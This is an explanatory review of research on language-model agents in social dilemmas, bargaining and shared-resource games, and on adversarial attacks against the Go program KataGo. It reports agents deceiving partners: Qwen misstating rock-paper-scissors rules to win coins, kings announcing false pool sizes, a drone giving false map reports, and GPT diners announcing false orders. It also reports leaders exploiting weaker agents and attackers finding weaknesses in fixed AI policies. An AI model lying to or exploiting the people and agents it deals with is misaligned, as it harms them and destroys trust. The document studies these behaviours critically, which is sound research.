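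All the trained models ended up greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores started above those of mutual defection and drifted down. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. In Trust and Split, the trained models still told each other the truth about their hands, but then both asked for all the coins. Ordinary training on a social dilemma therefore removed the cooperative habits that many prompted models show.

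Next, they paired a learning model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with fixed models that had not been trained on the game. One of these was GPT-5 nano, a small but generally more capable model from OpenAI. Qwen was still learning to play for about 150 training steps, but after that it earned more than GPT-5 nano, and the gap kept growing. They did only one run with GPT-5 nano because it was expensive to use. In three further runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, Qwen pulled ahead after only about 50 steps.

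Qwen won partly by misstating the rules. In one game it said that scissors beats rock, and so claimed the winning hand and the larger share. GPT-5 nano accepted the claim and the split. GPT-OSS-120B made the same mistake in another game, where it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. Both models surely knew how rock-paper-scissors works and could see the hands and requests from earlier rounds, but they failed to use this information. Piche and colleagues ran both models at a low reasoning setting, so a higher one might have protected them.

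### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being so easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's advantage is how much more an agent can expect to earn after taking it than it earns on average from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to A₁(t), the agent's own advantage at step t. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

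A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount rate and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets records how well things have gone for the agent lately. If they have gone well, the agent learns to favour actions that are good for its partner. If they have gone badly, it learns to favour actions that are bad for its partner.

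Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. When the partner does something that helps the agent, the agent can therefore encourage it to do so again by making its next rewards good. After a harmful move, the agent can discourage a repeat by making them bad.

The simplified prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of LOLA shows how this leads to tit-for-tat. There, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose both players currently cooperate half the time, with γ = 0.9 and β = 2, and only one round has passed. If we ignore later rounds, cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. The last column adds the new term.

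| Last round | Agent's advantage in that round | Adjusted advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.5 | +0.31 |
| Only the partner cooperated | +1.5 | +1.93 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1.5 | −2.93 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1.31 |

The agent learns to cooperate after its partner cooperates and to defect after its partner defects. With β = 1, the first figure would be −0.10, and cooperation between the two would decay. Piche and colleagues found in experiments that a small β led back to greedy play. A large β also caused problems, because an agent could increase the added term by making its own results worse.

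The method needs both players' rewards during training but not afterwards. Unlike LOLA, it is also practical for a model with billions of parameters.

With more than two players, retaliation becomes less precise. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, in which the same record of the agent's past results multiplies every other player's advantage. Under this formula, an agent exploited by one player has a reason to treat all the others worse. The record also doesn't distinguish between causes, so the agent responds the same way whether a partner harms it through clumsiness or greed.

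### Tests against cooperators, defectors and an exploiter

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents with Advantage Alignment in each game and tested them against several kinds of partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In the bargaining game without messages, they reached about 86% of the full cooperative score with one another, but they were less forgiving than tit-for-tat, and a single defection could end cooperation permanently.

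In Trust and Split, the agents cooperated with one another and almost always defected against defectors. Piche and colleagues then froze one of the agents and trained a new model against it, as they had done with GPT-5 nano. The new model learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the best response to a partner that retaliates.

The method failed in two of the eight training runs in Trust and Split, which ended in constant defection. In those runs, the models' language also degraded and they stopped following the required format, so the cause may have been unstable training rather than the incentives. The agents also took some advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally. Retaliation protects an agent from defectors, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

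### Agents trained on the sum of rewards

Piche and colleagues trained the cooperators in the Trust and Split tests on the sum of both players' rewards. This is probably the most obvious way to train a kind agent, because each point for its partner counts as much as a point for itself. Two such agents earned 49.9 points each per round, almost the maximum of 50, but they earned 17.5 against defectors.

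That is well below the 27.5 that agents earn when both defect. It is also below the 25 that a cooperator should earn if it always asks for ten coins when it has the winning hand, so these agents presumably gave coins away in some rounds even when they had that hand.

Duque and colleagues found the same weakness in small networks that they trained from scratch. In a bargaining game, agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards did well together but did not learn to retaliate when selfishly trained agents exploited them. They also tested a seven-player version of Harvest in which five copies of an agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1, agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, agents trained on their own reward scored 0.94, and agents trained on the sum scored 0.39. Guo and colleagues had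 found that agents trained on the sum did better than selfish ones when there were no exploiters in the orchard.

One explanation is that an agent trained only with cooperative partners never meets a defector, so it never learns how to respond to one. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperators had the same kind of training, and defectors exploited them too in the game Coins.

More experience would not necessarily help, because retaliation can lower the agent's reward. Suppose an agent in Trust and Split has the losing hand and its partner always asks for ten coins. If the agent asks for nothing, the two earn 100 points between them. If it retaliates by asking for ten, they earn 55. An agent that maximises the sum should keep asking for nothing, even though its partner will never do the same. Retaliation can raise the sum only if it changes what the partner does later, which it can't do when the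 partner always defects.

Training on the sum uses the advantage A₁ + A₂, so the partner's interests always have a weight of 1. Advantage Alignment gives them a weight that depends on how well the agent has done, and that weight can become negative.

If an agent trained to be kind to weaker partners scores highly among copies of itself, that does not show that its kindness will last with other partners. Unconditional kindness also rewards a partner for defecting, so a partner that is still learning will tend to become a defector. Even a less capable partner can learn this, because it only needs to try asking for more coins and detect that its score goes up.

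### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions, called visits, it examines before each move. It remains very strong. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

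KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker started from random play and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo. It could not read KataGo's parameters, but it could query the network about any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker with about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The second attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an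 hour a move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker loses to human amateurs, who do not have this weakness. Its ability is so specific to KataGo's weakness that increasing its search beyond 600 visits brought no benefit.

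People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the attack already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against one of the newer networks at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

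In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defence, after more than twice as much of this practice. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker to beat the defender, then training the defender to beat that attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The table shows how often attackers trained or adapted against each program beat it. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

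| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with extra practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra practice, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with extra practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not end them. After the nine-round contest, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker from outside the contest still won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the contest did give some protection. Most successful attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would hardly tell apart. One new kind of attack induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and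 won 91% of games at 512 visits.

KataGo trains by playing itself, which may explain why the weakness persists. Its developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that large rings are rare in these games. KataGo therefore gets little practice with them, which leaves many flaws for an attacker to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning gives a player little reason to explore. Agents trained on the sum of rewards have a similar gap in their experience.

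### Learning against a fixed opponent

In Trust and Split, as in Go, only the weaker side was learning. Qwen and the Go attackers could play the same opponent repeatedly and adjust to whatever worked against it. The victims' general ability, gained elsewhere, was little help against an opponent that specialised in exploiting them. Wang and colleagues note that this situation is common because developers usually release models with fixed parameters.

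However, a fixed agent isn't always exploited. The frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment also did not change, but its policy already included a response to defection. This result calls for some caution because, in the Go experiments, each defence looked sound until someone trained a new attacker. Piche and colleagues gave each exploiter of the frozen agent about 12 hours on a single processor, and a longer or more varied search might find a weakness.

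Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers learn to beat it. In a social dilemma, this could create a different weakness, because a shaper such as M-FOS can exploit the updates. The defender would need to learn in a way that does not reward the attacker.

Unlike Trust and Split, Go is zero-sum, so no policy can make cooperation the attacker's best reply, and the only defence is to play well in every position an attacker can reach. In Trust and Split, a player can protect itself by withholding coins from a partner that defects, even if it hasn't seen that partner's trick before.

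Playing safely also limits how many points a player can earn in Trust and Split, unlike in Go, where a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. A Trust and Split player that always asks for ten coins is guaranteed an average of 27.5 points a round, whatever its partner says or does. But two such players would each miss out on another 22.5 points a round that they could have earned by cooperating.

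## Unequal power over a shared resource

In Go and in Trust and Split, the two sides had the same powers but differed in ability. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) instead studies four agents that run on the same language model and share a pool of money, under rules that give one agent more power than the others. Borah prompted the agents without training them on the game.

### One pool, four conditions

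The pool starts at $120, and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round an ordinary agent can take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool falls to zero and the game is over. An agent that takes z dollars in a round earns

z/3 + (amount remaining after everyone has taken)/4.

An agent that takes $3 more gains 1 point directly, but everyone's share of the remainder, including its own, falls by 0.75 points. Its net gain is 0.25 points, while each of the other three agents loses 0.75. In a single round, selfish agents would therefore take as much as they can, although the group earns most if nobody takes anything.

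Restraint is worthwhile over several rounds because whatever the agents leave in the pool doubles. If they leave 60, the pool grows back to 120, so they can take 60 between them every round without depleting it. If they split this evenly, each takes 15 and earns 20 points a round.

| Condition | Powers of the fourth agent |
|---|---|
| Equals | None beyond the others'; all four choose at once |
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took, with the same $30 limit |
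| King | Moves last and can take everything that remains |
| Misreporting king | Also sees the true size of the pool and announces it, truthfully or not, before the others choose |

The boss has an advantage in both timing and information. The king differs from the boss only in having no limit.

A selfish king that plans ahead would take only the part of the pool above 60 until the last round, and then take everything. Suppose the others leave 60. If the king takes it all, it gets 20 points instead of 15, but the game ends. Even with only one more round to come, the king does better by leaving the 60, because it gets 15 points now and the pool is full in the last round. If the other three then take 30 each, the king can still take the last 30, worth 10 points, for a total of 25.

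### How many pools survived

Borah ran each condition five times with each model. The table gives the number of runs that reached round 12 for the six models in the main comparison, with the group's average total earnings in brackets.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 (1,052) | 5 (1,083) | 5 (953) | 3 (640) |
| GPT-5 | 5 (925) | 5 (942) | 0 (185) | 0 (178) |
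| GPT-4o mini | 5 (1,032) | 0 (195) | 0 (42) | 0 (46) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (920) | 2 (512) | 0 (62) | 0 (60) |
| o3 | 5 (929) | 2 (704) | 2 (551) | 1 (587) |
| o4-mini | 2 (611) | 0 (312) | 0 (54) | 0 (49) |

Borah also tested five other models. When the agents had equal power, every model kept the pool going in all its runs. With a king, Gemini 3.1 Flash kept it going in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.2 in three, while Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B failed in every run. With a king that misreported, only DeepSeek kept it going, again in three runs.

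Across the eleven models, 52 of 55 runs reached round 12 with equals, 36 with a boss, 15 with a king and 7 with a misreporting king. Relative to equals, the models' survival rates fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a misreporting king.

Limiting how much the boss could take made a large difference. In the six-model comparison, groups lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5 groups lasted all 12 rounds with a boss but only 3.8 with a king. Capping what the strongest agent can take is the only remedy the experiment tests, and it works without changing the model.

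Each condition had only five runs, and their results were often nearly identical because Borah set the models' randomness to zero. For example, Llama groups whose members had equal power earned 920 every time. In further tests with more randomness, GPT-4o groups with a king reached the last round in four or five runs out of five, while GPT-4o mini groups never did. The contrast between those two models is fairly reliable, but smaller differences in the table may not be.

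Borah also measured how much of what the others left the leader took, averaged over the rounds.

| Model | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 40% | 87% |
| o3 | 18% | 42% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 90% | 80% |

The averages for all eleven models are 32%, 57% and 70%. Borah reports a strong negative correlation between this measure and how long the pool lasted (r = −0.86), and concludes that the leader largely determines the outcome. But the correlation is partly built into the measure, because a king that empties the pool in round 1 scores 100%, while emptying it in round 12 adds only about 8 percentage points to the average.

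### Who gained when the pool survived

The weaker agents can still end up worse off when the pool survives. Borah reports each group's total earnings and how evenly they were split among its members. If the three ordinary agents in a group earned the same amount, these figures imply the following approximate earnings.

| Group | Leader | Each ordinary agent | Each agent among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
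| GPT-5 with a boss | 294 | 216 | 231 |
| GPT-4o with a king | 276 | 226 | 263 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash with a king | 192 | 241 | 230 |

With GPT-5, the boss took about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, which kept the total just under $60. The boss gained 63 points compared with an agent among equals, and each worker lost 15. Every pool survived, but this is still exploitation when measured against mutual cooperation. An o3 worker's written reasoning suggests how this can happen, since it expected the boss to take $30 and concluded that the workers should take no more than $30 between them. As with extortion, the weaker side protected the joint gains by accepting a smaller share.

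With Gemini, the peasants did better than the king. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable 60 in every round, while the king did so in only one. Moving last is a disadvantage for an agent trying to preserve the pool, because if the others take too much money first, it has to take less to compensate.

Kings that emptied the pool immediately also did badly. In one run, GPT-4o mini's king took $72 of the remaining $78 in the first round. Over the whole game, it earned 25.5 points and its peasants earned about 6 each, while an agent in a group of GPT-4o mini equals earned about 258.

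### Restraint until the last round

GPT-4o's king usually took a moderate amount for 11 rounds and a very large one in the twelfth. In one run, the peasants had been taking $12 each and the king $15, which left $69. In the last round, the king's share jumped to about $75. Compared with taking nothing, this raised the king's score by about 6 points and lowered each peasant's by about 19. The king explained that in the final month "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". GPT-4o's peasants wrote much the same, but they took more than an equal share in less than 1% of their decisions over the whole game.

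A selfish king that plans ahead and a king that cares about its peasants would behave similarly until the last round, so the last round helps tell them apart. GPT-4o's peasants were protected mostly by the value of future rounds to the king. The king may also have been somewhat generous. Leaving $69 instead of $60 gave each peasant an extra 2.25 points a round and lowered the king's own score by 0.75, though the king may have misjudged how much the pool needed.

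Groups of equally powerful agents also seem to empty the pool in the last round. Several of them earned exactly 920 points, which is what a group gets by taking 60 a round for 11 rounds (880 points) and then emptying the pool (40 more). Unequal power increased the damage one agent could do, but it did not create the incentive to take everything at the end.

### Why other pools collapsed early

Renaming the king and peasants hardly changed the results. When Borah reran the king condition with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A", GPT-4o mini still emptied the pool in about one round and GPT-4o still preserved it for 12. The test covers only two models, and the labels are the only change that Borah describes, so the prompt may still have told Agent D that it had a "sovereign right" to whatever remained.

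Poor arithmetic does not explain the collapses either. In a separate test of 50 questions, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount every time. But as king, it compared the payoffs for a single round and took nearly everything. Llama's agents made a different mistake. In the first round the peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, so the pool recovered only to $30. The peasants then took $9 each, which would have been modest with a full pool but left only $3 in this one.

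In other groups, the peasants grabbed first because they expected the king to take whatever they left. This was common with o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. An o4-mini peasant argued that "backward induction predicts that everyone will grab the maximum each period". That is true of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but in this game even a selfish king has reason to leave $60 in the pool until the last round. In the first round, o4-mini's peasants took $27 each on average, so most of the pool was gone before the king moved.

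The prompts may have encouraged some of this, because they give a formula for each agent's payoff "this month" but no instruction to maximize the total over the game. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, adding one sentence about the whole game changed how some reasoning models played. Borah's published prompts also leave out the rule that the pool collapses below $12. GPT-4o mini's king left $6 as a reasonable amount for the pool to recover from, and under the rules in its prompt, the $6 would have become $12. The missing rule doesn't explain why the kings from Mistral and Gemma took every dollar in the first round. A trained king would have had many games in which to learn what happens after it empties the pool.

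To study motives, two people labelled 360 samples of the models' written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. They agreed closely, and found the ordinary agents more prosocial than the leaders in most cases. For GPT-5's leaders, the share of reasoning labelled prosocial fell from 80% as bosses to 25% as kings and 0% as misreporting kings. These figures need some caution because Borah describes sampling ten pieces of reasoning for each model, role and condition, and ten samples with one label each cannot produce percentages such as 87%. The labels may also confuse concern for others with long-term self-interest. An o3 king that left exactly $60 explained that this would maximise its own total over the 12 months.

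### Kings that misreport the pool

In the six-model comparison, the king announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models announced too little, which could persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o mini announced $150, more than the pool can hold. The high rate is weak evidence that models lie spontaneously, because the prompt told the king that its announcement did not have to be true and asked it to explain its "strategy".

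The peasants' prompt included the pool's value, $120, and a warning that the king might not be truthful, so they could have detected a lie in the first round. One o3 peasant did notice that the announced $80 was false, but still took only $9.

Misreporting affected who got the money more clearly than how long it lasted. Groups lasted 4.5 rounds on average with an ordinary king and 3.8 with a misreporting king, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But earnings became significantly less equal, and the king took a larger share of what remained. Some of this may have happened because the king behaved differently when it could lie, rather than because the peasants believed its reports. In the first round of one ordinary game, GPT-4o's king took none of the remaining $84. In a game where it could lie, it took $60 of the remaining $93.

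### What people did with the same powers

Borah's design comes from an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) divided 280 students into 70 groups of four and had each group play a single round for money. In the version with a common pool, a king significantly reduced the group's earnings, but a boss did not. The peasants also took more than players in groups with equal power did.

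Human kings took about $48 on average, not $18.16 as Borah reports. Cox and colleagues plotted $30 minus the amount taken, which gave a value of −18.16. The model closest to the human average in the first round was therefore Llama, at $60, not GPT-4o, at $17.40. Four of the six models took less than the human kings in that round. GPT-4o's last round is a better comparison because the students also knew that there would be no later rounds. Human kings took about 69% of what their peasants left, whereas GPT-4o's king took about 89% in the run described above.

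Kings took far less when the money started out as private property. In another version with equivalent payoffs, each student began with $10 and could contribute to a group fund, which tripled the contributions. The king could take from the fund. Peasants contributed about as much as those in the common-pool version left in the pool, but kings took only $0.63 on average, compared with $18.16 on the same scale. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who contributes their own money is being generous, which invites generosity in return, whereas a peasant who takes even a little from a common pool makes the king worse off. The players' powers and possible payoffs were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how the king saw the peasants' choices.

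The pattern partly holds in repeated play. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, again found that unequal power reduced efficiency, especially when players took from a common resource. The weaker players earned less than the stronger one in that game, but not in the game where they contributed to the resource. Borah tested language models only on the taking game, and nobody appears to have replicated that experiment or tested them on the contribution game.

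## Unequal bargaining skill and unequal information

Borah's kings gained from a rule that let them take whatever the others had left. But in a negotiation, the other side can refuse any deal, so a stronger agent gains only by bargaining better or knowing more. Most of the experiments below prompt language models to play a role, while a few near the end train them on the negotiation itself.

### A market run by agents

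In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude, let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and the answers went into their agent's prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, the differences in the table probably come from the models rather than from the people or their belongings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good.

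| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These effects are large for such a small market. The median price was $12, and the average participant took part in 5.4 deals in the one market whose deals were carried out in real life. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

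The price effects are less certain than the effect on the number of deals because they cover only items that sold. Anthropic notes that the estimates would be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals. Simple averages overstate the effect of the buyer's model even more. Opus sellers got an average of $5.55 more from Haiku buyers ($24.18) than from Opus buyers ($18.63), but the difference is only $2.45 when comparing sales of the same item, so the Haiku buyers had probably also bought more expensive things.

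Participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair and each end meaning unfair to a different side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, though if the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a disadvantage in both roles would cancel out in the average. Participants also showed no statistically significant preference for either agent's results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus agent's results and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's. With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been significant, so a modest preference for Opus could have gone undetected.

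Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked them to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. When Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could easily be chance. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models.

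Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more directly. Employees brought in books to exchange, and the company re-ran each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. According to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, agents told to be tough did slightly better, and some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with a book.

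### Weak buyers and weak sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much a weak agent costs when larger sums are at stake. They prompted nine language models to haggle over real cars, electronics and homes for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. As a baseline, DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, and the researchers then replaced one side with a weaker model. The table gives the change in the average price across the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, calculated from the average payments they report.

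| Weaker model | As buyer, pays | As seller, receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

Weak buyers appear to lose much less than weak sellers, but the most they could lose was also smaller. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled on average only 6.1% below the retail price, so a weak buyer facing the same seller could lose little more than that discount unless it paid above retail. GPT-3.5 got a 3.0% discount, giving up about half of what a stronger buyer would have saved. A weak seller can lose much more because the price can drop to its wholesale cost or below.

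Both Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a news article about their work, describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages measure the fall in price. The percentage fall in profit must be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and sells for $86 instead of $100, the price is 14% lower but the profit is 70% lower.

Some of the weak agents' losses came from simple mistakes. The prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and buyers accepted. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better deals in both roles. These models share a developer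 and much of their training, so this is fairly good evidence that capability itself matters.

The stronger side's advantage also depends on what is being negotiated. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with business-school students who were finishing a negotiation course. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains from the deal. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

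When a negotiation covers several issues, skill can also increase the total gains. If a candidate cares most about location and a recruiter about salary, each can give way on the other's main concern. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 0.96 on a normalised scale of joint gains, compared with 0.87 for pairs of students. A weaker party could then accept a slightly smaller share of the total and still gain more. However, more capable models may take longer to reach agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in a set of supply-chain negotiations with private information, the most capable group of models needed 3.25 rounds on average and the least capable 2.75, and points out that this is a disadvantage if delay is costly.

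### Knowing the other side's limit

A seller usually has a lowest acceptable price and a buyer a highest one, and both gain from a deal at any price in between. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when the seller learns about the buyer's position. They prompted one agent to act as a supplier that knew its production cost, c, and another to act as a purchaser that knew the most it could pay, m. The two named prices for up to ten rounds, and a deal closed when they named the same price, p. The researchers measured exploitation by

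I = (p − c)/(m − c),

which is the supplier's share of the gains. At 0 the purchaser keeps everything, at 1 the supplier does, and at 0.5 they split the gains evenly.

The supplier's extra knowledge came in four levels. At the lowest, it had none. At the second, it had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. At the third, it knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier. At the highest, it also knew m. Huang and colleagues ran the test with two sets of values, both of which left 80 to divide.

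| Values | Highest index | Price at that index | Price with an even split | Purchaser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 40, m = 120 | 0.56 | 85 | 80 | 35 |
| c = 70, m = 150 | 0.68 | 124 | 110 | 26 |

In both cases, the index was highest when the supplier knew m. The purchaser still gained from the deal, but got less than half of the total gain.

Smaller amounts of knowledge had no consistent effect. The vague hint slightly lowered the index with the first set of values and raised it with the second. With the second set, almost no deals closed at the third level. Perhaps the supplier knew that it could demand a lot but not how much, a problem that knowing m would solve. But each condition had only three runs, so chance could explain these differences. The index also leaves out failed negotiations, in which the supplier earns nothing, so a supplier that demands too much can have a high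 index but low average earnings.

Knowing a partner's priorities is less useful when a negotiation covers several issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models with accurate information about their partner's priorities gained little from it, and the partner often gained more. The informed models acted on the information but failed to get enough in return on their own priorities. A price ceiling is easier to use, because the supplier only has to hold out for a price close to it.

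A better-informed agent can also mislead its partner. Huang and colleagues tested this with two simulated drones exploring a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. Only one drone could see the map, and the other relied on its reports. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight games, 72 of the informed drone's 128 reports were false.

In the first round of one game, the informed drone reported that a cell worth 2 points was worth nothing and that a cell worth 1 point was worth 2. Its partner chose the second cell, and the informed drone took the first. It told the same kind of lie in the third and fourth rounds. Each time the team earned 3 points, the most possible from the available cells, but the informed drone got 2 of those points. The instruction to put the team first did not prevent these lies because they did not reduce the team's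 score.

### Why Llama lost by hearing more

The Diner's Dilemma of Shi and colleagues involves a different kind of information, because every agent hears what the others say they will order. A single Llama agent did badly among GPT or Claude agents, and worse when it announced last. Claude and GPT agents in the same group all earned about 2.00, because both models ordered the expensive meal almost every time. They announced the cheap meal about 90% of the time in the first round, but by the fourth they announced their orders truthfully. Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its treating announcements as commitments when Claude and GPT do not.

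In a single round, the announcements have no value to a selfish diner. The expensive meal is worth 5 points more to the diner who eats it and adds 6 to the bill, but the five diners split the bill, so that diner pays only 1.20 of the increase. Ordering it therefore gains a diner 3.80, whatever the others do. The announcements matter only to a diner who is willing to cooperate if the others will, and false ones lead that diner to cooperate alone. The diner who announces last hears four announcements before speaking, and so has more false information to act on.

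The third column in the table lists how often Llama ordered the cheap meal, calculated from the average earnings. This is possible because the payoffs depend only on how many diners order each meal.

| The single Llama's partners and position | Partners' announcements that were deceptive | Llama's orders that were cheap | Llama earns | Each partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Llama announces first | 79% | 31% | 0.82 | 2.37 |
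| GPT, Llama announces last | 88% | 58% | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude, Llama announces first | 14% | 52% | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude, Llama announces last | 26% | 56% | −0.10 | 2.67 |

The results with GPT support the explanation that Llama treated the announcements it received as true. Most of GPT's announcements were deceptive, and Llama ordered the cheap meal almost twice as often when it announced last.

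The results with Claude are harder to explain that way. Claude's announcements were mostly honest, so Llama was usually told that its partners would order the expensive meal, and it still chose the cheap one about half the time. In groups of five Llamas, the agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap meal, which greatly lowers its payoff when its partners order the expensive one.

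"Trusting" may also be the wrong word for Llama. After each round, the agents rated how much they trusted one another on a scale from 1 to 5, and Llama's average ratings of the GPT agents were between 1.2 and 1.8. Llama apparently did not act on this distrust to protect itself. It also did not always lose. In groups of two Llamas and three GPTs, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPTs 1.53, a reversal that the trust explanation does not predict.

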